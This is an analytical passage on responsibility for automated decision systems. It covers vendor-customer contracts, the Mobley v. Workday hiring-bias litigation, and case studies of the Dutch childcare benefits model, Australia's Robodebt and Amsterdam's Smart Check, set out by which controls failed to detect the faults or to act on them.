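Vendors can sometimes detect faults that no single customer could. Suppose 100 employers use the same tool with the same settings, and at each one it shortlists 15 of the 50 women who apply and 20 of the 50 men. Any one employer could reasonably attribute the difference to chance. Across all 100, the totals are 1,500 of 5,000 women and 2,000 of 5,000 men, a difference far too large to be chance. The vendor can discover this only if employers tell it applicants' sex. It should also combine results only from employers with similar jobs and settings, since combining dissimilar ones can create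 or hide a gap.

The contract should therefore state what information each side provides, and when. The hospital needs access for audits, which some public bodies already require, as well as notice before an update, a record of what changed and the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one. It also needs the logs in a format it can read, even after the contract ends. In return, it should tell the vendor about successful appeals that reveal a fault in the software, because other customers' software probably has the same fault.

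A contract can divide the cost of a mistake, but it may not protect either side from a lawsuit. If the vendor limits its liability to one year's fees of $100,000 and the hospital has to pay rejected applicants $1 million, the hospital would bear at least $900,000. A low limit also gives the vendor less reason to prevent expensive mistakes.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

An American lawsuit is testing whether applicants can hold a vendor responsible for discrimination in hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that companies using Workday's screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. Workday denies the claims. It said in a statement reported in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* that its tools do not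 make hiring decisions and that customers keep full control.

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), Judge Rita Lin allowed part of a discrimination case to proceed. US discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. Lin held that a vendor can be an agent if employers have delegated one of their traditional tasks to it, such as rejecting applicants, whether people or software carry out the task.

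She gave the example of a vendor that deliberately designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges without telling the employers. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they did not know, so if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be.

Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, so the order does not establish that Workday discriminated. She contrasted the alleged role of Workday's software with applying an employer's criteria "in a rote way". A vendor whose software only applies the employer's fixed rule may therefore have a better defence. According to The Spokesman-Review, Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept the claims that the software had a worse effect on certain groups, even if nobody intended it.

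In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective age claim. In June 2026 she let the applicants use California law even for jobs in other states and countries, according to Insurance Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the applicants had adequately alleged that Workday designs and operates its tools from California. A vendor may therefore have to follow its home state's law wherever its customers are.

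In September 2026 the applicants asked Lin to approve a class action over race, sex, age and disability discrimination. According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, they argue that Workday used the same screening design for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it discriminates. *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* (Hoff, 2026) reports that they also say separate lawsuits would be unrealistic because the case is so expensive and complex.

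Workday opposed the class action on 10 November and asked Judge Lin to break up the age-discrimination group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. She had not ruled on the group when Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) appeared two days later. Both requests are due for a hearing on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

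Workday argues that each customer switches features on and configures them, that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that no evidence shows its AI scored most of the people in the age group. It adds that applicants reported the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weak evidence, because most applicants for a job don't get it, with or without AI, so a tool could lower their chances without changing what most of them experience.

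The point about configuration is stronger, because if employers used different features and settings, the results of one test may not apply to all of them. But if every applicant has to sue separately, most will probably give up, and a fault that affects many employers may never reach a court.

The dispute also shows how missing records can leave responsibility unsettled. Bot Mutiny reports that Workday argued the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data obtained for the case did not include it. A lawsuit may not supply the missing facts either, because an employer can defeat a discrimination claim without a court deciding whether the employer used AI. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two other cases that show this.

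The hospital group can avoid much of this uncertainty by also logging which features were on for each applicant and keeping applicants' ages for disparity tests. The contract should specify which company keeps these records and for how long, because a rejected applicant may sue after the hospital group has changed vendors.

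## Three public cases traced through every layer

Two of the three cases are welfare scandals, one Dutch and one Australian, in which a government wrongly demanded money from people who depended on it. Both are far better documented than most private failures because official inquiries can demand documents and question the people involved, while rejected job applicants, for example, rarely obtain the records that would show who was at fault. In the third case, the city of Amsterdam abandoned its fraud model, Smart Check, after trying it on real welfare applicants. The questions for each case are what the system did, which controls could have caught the fault, who knew about it and when, and what ended the harm.

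### The Dutch risk model and the all-or-nothing rule

The Dutch government helps parents pay for childcare with a benefit that depends on their income. Dienst Toeslagen, the benefits office within the tax authority, pays the money in advance and corrects the amount later. The fullest account of what went wrong is *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of an inquiry committee of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. A risk model influenced which claims a caseworker examined, and a strict reading of the law determined how much a family lost if the caseworker found a defect.

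The office used the model from April 2013 to November 2019. According to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Kamerbrief inzake Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)* (2021), a letter to parliament, the model learned from past claims that staff had judged correct or incorrect. Caseworkers examined the highest-scoring claims as time allowed. The indicators included income, being single and whether the applicant was Dutch. Another was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, because a number issued long after its holder's birth suggests immigration. A document from the Eerste Kamer (2024), the Dutch senate, records that this indicator also had a discriminatory effect. Removing nationality, which the office used until October 2018, would therefore not have been enough to prevent discrimination.

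Until October 2019, the office treated claimants as entitled to nothing if their claim had even a small defect. In written answers in April 2024, the inquiry committee listed defects that had led the office to reclaim the full amount, including a wrong date of birth, a missing signature and incomplete proof of payment. Some families had to repay more than €100,000.

The strict repayment rule increased the financial harm the model could cause. Suppose a parent received €12,000 in a year and could not prove that she had paid €400 of her own share. Under a proportionate rule she might repay €400, but under the strict rule she owed €12,000. If the model raised her chance of a check from 2% to 10%, her expected loss rose from €240 to €1,200 under the strict rule, and from €8 to €40 under the proportionate one. A fair model would have distributed the losses differently, but each family it selected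 would still have faced the same demand.

### What the Dutch controls caught

The model went through almost no technical testing before launch. On 21 April 2013 a television programme reported benefit fraud by people from Bulgaria. Four days later, the head of the tax authority and two managers decided to speed up work on the model, and staff developed, tested and launched it over the weekend of the king's inauguration. They chose indicators from experience and did not check whether these predicted incorrect claims. In a simple case of the problem of many hands, the consultancy Deloitte, which the office had hired to develop the model, assumed that the office would assess the effects on data protection, and neither of them did.

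A disparity test would have shown a very uneven selection. The Tweede Kamer inquiry reprints figures that the office gave an advisory committee in December 2019. In the highest-ranked group, 87% of applicants were single, compared with 14% of other applicants; 82% had a family income below €20,000, compared with 7%; and 21% were not Dutch, compared with 5%. Poor families receive the largest benefits, which explains part of the difference, but the ministry could not rule out bias.

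A separate fixed rule sent claims above €20,000 a year for checking, and it too selected the poorest families. Staff trained the model on the results of checks, so many of its training examples came from the groups it selected most often.

Records were poor as well. The Ministerie van Financiën wrote that staff regularly gave the model new examples, but Deloitte had noted in 2016 that the office did not retrain it regularly and that staff did not understand the risk scores well. The inquiry committee could not reconstruct how the model had worked, because the ministry supplied only two training databases, from 2014 and 2019, and no results from the model's runs.

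The ministry emphasised one organisational control, human review, and told parliament that caseworkers, never the model, decided on claims. That may be accurate, but human review gave little protection when caseworkers had to apply the all-or-nothing rule, because a reviewer who correctly noticed a missing signature could do more damage than one who overlooked it.

At the debt collection stage, staff sometimes skipped review. Parents could ask for a repayment plan based on their means, unless the tax authority decided that the debt resulted from intent or gross negligence. For 13 days in February 2016, staff cleared a backlog by applying that finding to everyone whose childcare benefit debt for a year exceeded €3,000, with a €5,000 threshold for other benefits. The rule affected about 990 people, and nobody examined the facts for about 920 of them.

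Education did not solve the problem, because staff who noticed something wrong could do little about it. A memo from August 2009, before the model existed, described unrest among staff who sensed something wrong in a case but were not allowed to depart from their instructions. Parents often lacked basic information. In 2014 the office stopped payments to 232 parents who used the same childminding agency. Many objected but could not argue their case properly, because the office had not told them which documents were missing or wrong.

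Legal remedies were slow and then failed. Objections could go unanswered for up to 18 months, sometimes because managers had moved staff from objections to fraud detection to meet a financial target. Payments often stopped in the meantime. The district court in Rotterdam departed from the all-or-nothing rule several times, but the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, overturned every such judgment. When lower-court judges raised the problem at an informal meeting with the Council, its only reply was another ruling that upheld the rule without further reasons.

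The chair of the Council's Administrative Jurisdiction Division, which decides these cases, told the inquiry that the benefits office had misled the court about what happened to parents after they lost their cases. Its representatives had said that parents who were not at fault would get an affordable repayment plan, and that the office would not collect what they still owed after 24 months. In practice, the office often took more than parents could pay. The misleading statements partly explain the court's attitude, though the chair had an obvious interest in saying so. The committee still blamed the court, because the Rotterdam judgments had shown it how harsh the rule was.

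Outside bodies did detect faults. In 2017 the National Ombudsman reported that the office had put the 232 parents in an impossible position for a long time. In 2021 the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawful processing of nationality, including in the risk model. By then the model had been out of use for two years. The inquiry committee said the authority had never had enough resources or powers to supervise such data use properly.

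### Who knew about the Dutch rule

The benefits office and its ministries had internal warnings that the rule was harsh. In August 2013, civil servants at the social affairs ministry called full recovery a severe punishment for parents who did not know they had done anything wrong, according to the contents list of an earlier parliamentary report reproduced by NJB, a Dutch law journal. There were also serious objections inside the benefits office, but its director kept the rule because the ministry allowed no exceptions and the Council of State had approved it.

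The office cited the court's rulings as a reason to continue, while the court relied partly on the office's account of the consequences. This circular arrangement ended on 23 October 2019, when the Council of State abandoned the rule. The law had not changed, and the Tweede Kamer committee concluded that judges could have read it more leniently all along.

The data protection authority supplied the decisive evidence of discrimination in the model when it investigated how the office had used nationality and found no lawful basis. Little evidence was missing about the recovery rule, since parents' case files already showed families losing thousands of euros over small defects. That practice ended only when the highest court changed its mind.

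### Robodebt's calculation

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed rule, simple enough to work out on paper, to recover benefits from people who had supposedly under-reported their wages. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Department of Human Services took a person's yearly earnings from tax records, divided them by 26, and treated the result as income for each fortnight. If this was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the department asked for evidence to the contrary and demanded repayment if it received none.

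A woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lose her job, and correctly report no income for the 13 fortnights she spends on benefits. Her yearly earnings of A$26,000 average A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation therefore makes it look as if she concealed A$13,000, although every figure she and her employer gave was correct. The method is accurate only for people who earn the same amount all year, and many people on benefits do not.

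The process could turn a mismatch into a debt without an officer obtaining a payslip. Earlier sections described reviewers with too little time to find such evidence, but here the department passed that work to the person who might owe the money. The process went back to the financial year 2010–11, so someone who received a notice in late 2016 might have had to find payslips more than five years old.

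The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or nearly A$2,000 each on average.

### What the Australian controls caught

As in the earlier example of a miscoded disability payment, nothing triggered the usual technical controls. The department could have found the fault by comparing true fortnightly income with the average in 200 old cases with complete payslips. A disparity test between people in steady and irregular work would also have revealed it.

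Legal advice before launch was the organisational control that did work. According to the Law Society Journal, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, received advice in November 2014 that income averaging "did not accord with legislation". There is no evidence that it passed the advice to the Department of Human Services at that time.

A cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March 2015 as one of 51 budget proposals in the social services portfolio, 41 days after the Department of Human Services first submitted it to the minister. The proposal mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem, so the committee could not have learned of either from it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at the department, had intentionally misled Department of Social Services officials while they were preparing the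 proposal.

By the end of 2016, people were publicly criticising the scheme's accuracy and questioning whether it was lawful. The department paused it in January 2017, which shows it could stop. But it used the pause to improve recipients' experience of the process, then resumed averaging.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman began an investigation around the same time. A royal commission, an inquiry with strong legal powers, later found that Serena Wilson, an official at the Department of Social Services, did not mention the 2014 advice when she met the Ombudsman's staff. They later received the advice with a false explanation that the scheme had changed since the lawyers wrote it. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that she had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by four other people the royal commission had referred to it. It did not refer either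 official for prosecution, because key admissions were not admissible in criminal proceedings.

Accounts of the Ombudsman's April 2017 report differ. The anti-corruption commission writes that the Ombudsman found the scheme consistent with legislation and policy. The Canberra Times quotes the royal commission's view that the report avoided commenting on this and so gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". On either account, the investigation helped the scheme continue. The royal commission also criticised the acting Ombudsman for not getting outside legal advice. That seems fair despite the deception, because an independent lawyer could have judged the averaging method without relying on the department's explanation.

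Community Legal Centres Australia, an association of free legal services, cites numerous first-tier decisions of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal that rejected income averaging in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department could accept a defeat in one person's case and go on averaging everyone else's income. If it had been required to count lost appeals by cause, and to suspend the method after, say, ten defeats on the same point, the tribunal's decisions might have ended the scheme much earlier.

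The educational layer is harder to judge. A caseworker who understood irregular work would have recognised the problem, but the design left caseworkers few decisions where they could apply that knowledge. Recipients needed to know that the department had averaged their income and how to disprove the result.

### How Robodebt ended

In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. A court also ruled that year that the scheme was unlawful. In November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes. It later cancelled demands based on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected. In 2020 it reached a A$1.2 billion settlement with the victims.

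The legal layer supplied the decisive evidence in the Solicitor-General's advice, which reached much the same conclusion as the advice of 2014, before the scheme began. The conclusion was now much harder to set aside because the adviser had higher standing and litigation had added pressure.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the lawyers, the tribunal, the Ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that "did not or could not" prevent the scheme from continuing.

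### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam started work on Smart Check, a fairer fraud model, in 2021. The model learned from past applications for social assistance and labelled new ones as worth investigating or not. An enforcement employee then checked the label. The city ran a live pilot from April to July 2023, and said in the algorithm register that it would afterwards determine whether the new method was better for residents. Having an end date and a stated question makes a pilot easier to stop than a system that runs until someone objects.

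The city's technical controls worked up to a point, because tests exposed bias before the pilot. According to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, the early version unfairly targeted migrants and men. The city then reweighted the data, giving some past cases more influence on the model than others, and the bias turned against Dutch nationals and women. The Digital Speaker is a commentator's blog and weak evidence by itself, but the Rainforest Journalism Fund also reports bias against women in the live pilot.

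A correction can move a bias in this way because it balances groups in old data, and new applicants may have different circumstances. For example, women among the new applicants might more often have a combination of income and housing that was rare in the training files. The city could discover such effects only by running the model on new applications and comparing the results.

The Digital Speaker adds that the city consulted stakeholders. Consultation can reveal whether people object to being scored at all, which no accuracy test can show, but it cannot reliably predict which applicants a revised model will flag.

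The pilot showed that the system was neither fair nor effective, according to the investigation republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. Its ineffectiveness probably made the decision easier. If Smart Check had found far more fraud than caseworkers did, the city would have had to weigh that gain against the unfairness.

The decisive evidence therefore came from the organisational layer, which used technical tests to measure the bias. Outsiders could also examine the failure, because the city responded to a public records request by giving journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants. The pilot still exposed real applicants to a biased model for up to four months, with an employee's check as their main protection.

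### Failing to detect and failing to act

For each of the three cases, the table separates failures to detect, where a control missed the fault, from failures to act, where someone noticed the fault but the organisation kept running the system unchanged.

| Control | Childcare benefits | Robodebt | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | No detection; nobody tested the indicators | No detection; the software followed its instructions | Tests found bias; the city revised the model |
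| Organisational | Officials objected; managers kept the rule | Lawyers objected; the cabinet proposal omitted the problem | The pilot found remaining faults; the city stopped |
| Educational | Staff had doubts but had to follow instructions | Little room for staff to use what they knew | An employee checked labels; effect unclear |
| Legal | A lower court objected; the highest court overruled it until 2019 | The tribunal objected; the practice continued until 2019 | No part in the decision |
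| Institutional | The Ombudsman found faults in 2017; the rule continued | The Ombudsman did not stop the scheme in 2017 | Journalists examined the model afterwards |

The two scandals were mostly failures to act on known problems. Dutch civil servants described how harsh full recovery was six years and two months before the Council of State abandoned it. Australian lawyers identified the problem with averaging several months before the scheme started and five years before the government gave it up. If officials had acted on that advice, no one would have received a Robodebt notice.

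Discrimination in the Dutch model is the main exception. For years nobody measured whom the model selected, although the office had the data. More testing would have helped there, but it would have helped much less with averaging, because another report could have had as little effect as the legal advice.

The failures to act differed, and each needs its own remedy. Dutch managers followed a rule they had been told was too harsh, so someone outside the line of command needed the power to suspend it. Australian officials concealed the legal problem, which suggests that lawyers should give advice on legality directly to ministers. The tribunal's decisions reached the department, but each applied to only one person. A duty to look for other cases with the same fault would have given those decisions wider effect.

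Several outside checks also relied on information from the agency they were checking. The Council of State received an inaccurate account of debt collection, and the Ombudsman received one of the 2014 legal advice. Even after the Dutch scandal became public, the finance ministry told parliament in December 2021 that investigations into suspected organisers of benefit fraud had not used the risk model. A later state secretary corrected this in April 2022. Such dependence between controls is particularly damaging because the outside body adds its authority to the agency's mistake. Investigators can reduce it by asking for the instructions given to lawyers as well as the advice.

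Stopping also cost much less in Amsterdam. Robodebt was a budget measure, and the royal commissioner's preface, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes public servants going to great lengths to oblige ministers who wanted savings. The Dutch office had financial targets for finding fraud. Amsterdam had spent a lot on Smart Check, but the model was not yet part of its normal work, and the city did not have to repay thousands of people when it stopped. That is a good reason to run a live trial before anyone counts on the savings.

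### The limits of three chosen cases

These cases cannot show how often layered controls fail. Two are famous because the failures were enormous, and the third because journalists gained unusual access to it. A system whose reviewer corrected a bad threshold would not have led to an inquiry. They also cannot establish that most failures come from people not acting on warnings. Undetected faults are missing from the record, so inquiries tend to find warnings that someone ignored.

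Hindsight makes those warnings look clearer than they were. Suppose a department's lawyers object to 40 proposals a year and four of these later prove unlawful. An official who overrode every objection would be right in 36 cases, but an inquiry would examine one of the other four. This does not excuse hiding the advice from ministers, but a rule to stop after every warning would block the 36 lawful proposals too, and none of the inquiries considered that kind of loss.

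The comparison with Amsterdam is also imperfect. Smart Check's pilot came after the childcare scandal brought down the Dutch government. Officials may have stopped the pilot because they feared another scandal, and a city with the same test results but less fear might have continued. The systems also differed in size, and managers have less to defend after a few months of local trial than after years of national practice.

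The Dutch inquiry committee did not investigate what officials intended when they used nationality, so its report does not establish whether the discrimination was deliberate. An impact assessment might not have stopped the Dutch model, because the managers who launched it over a weekend under political pressure might have completed the form and gone ahead.

All three systems served public welfare agencies, and none was an AI agent. Parliaments can force such agencies to hand over their files. A private employer whose system had a similar fault might settle with a few applicants and keep its records private, so its controls could fail in ways that never appear in a public inquiry.
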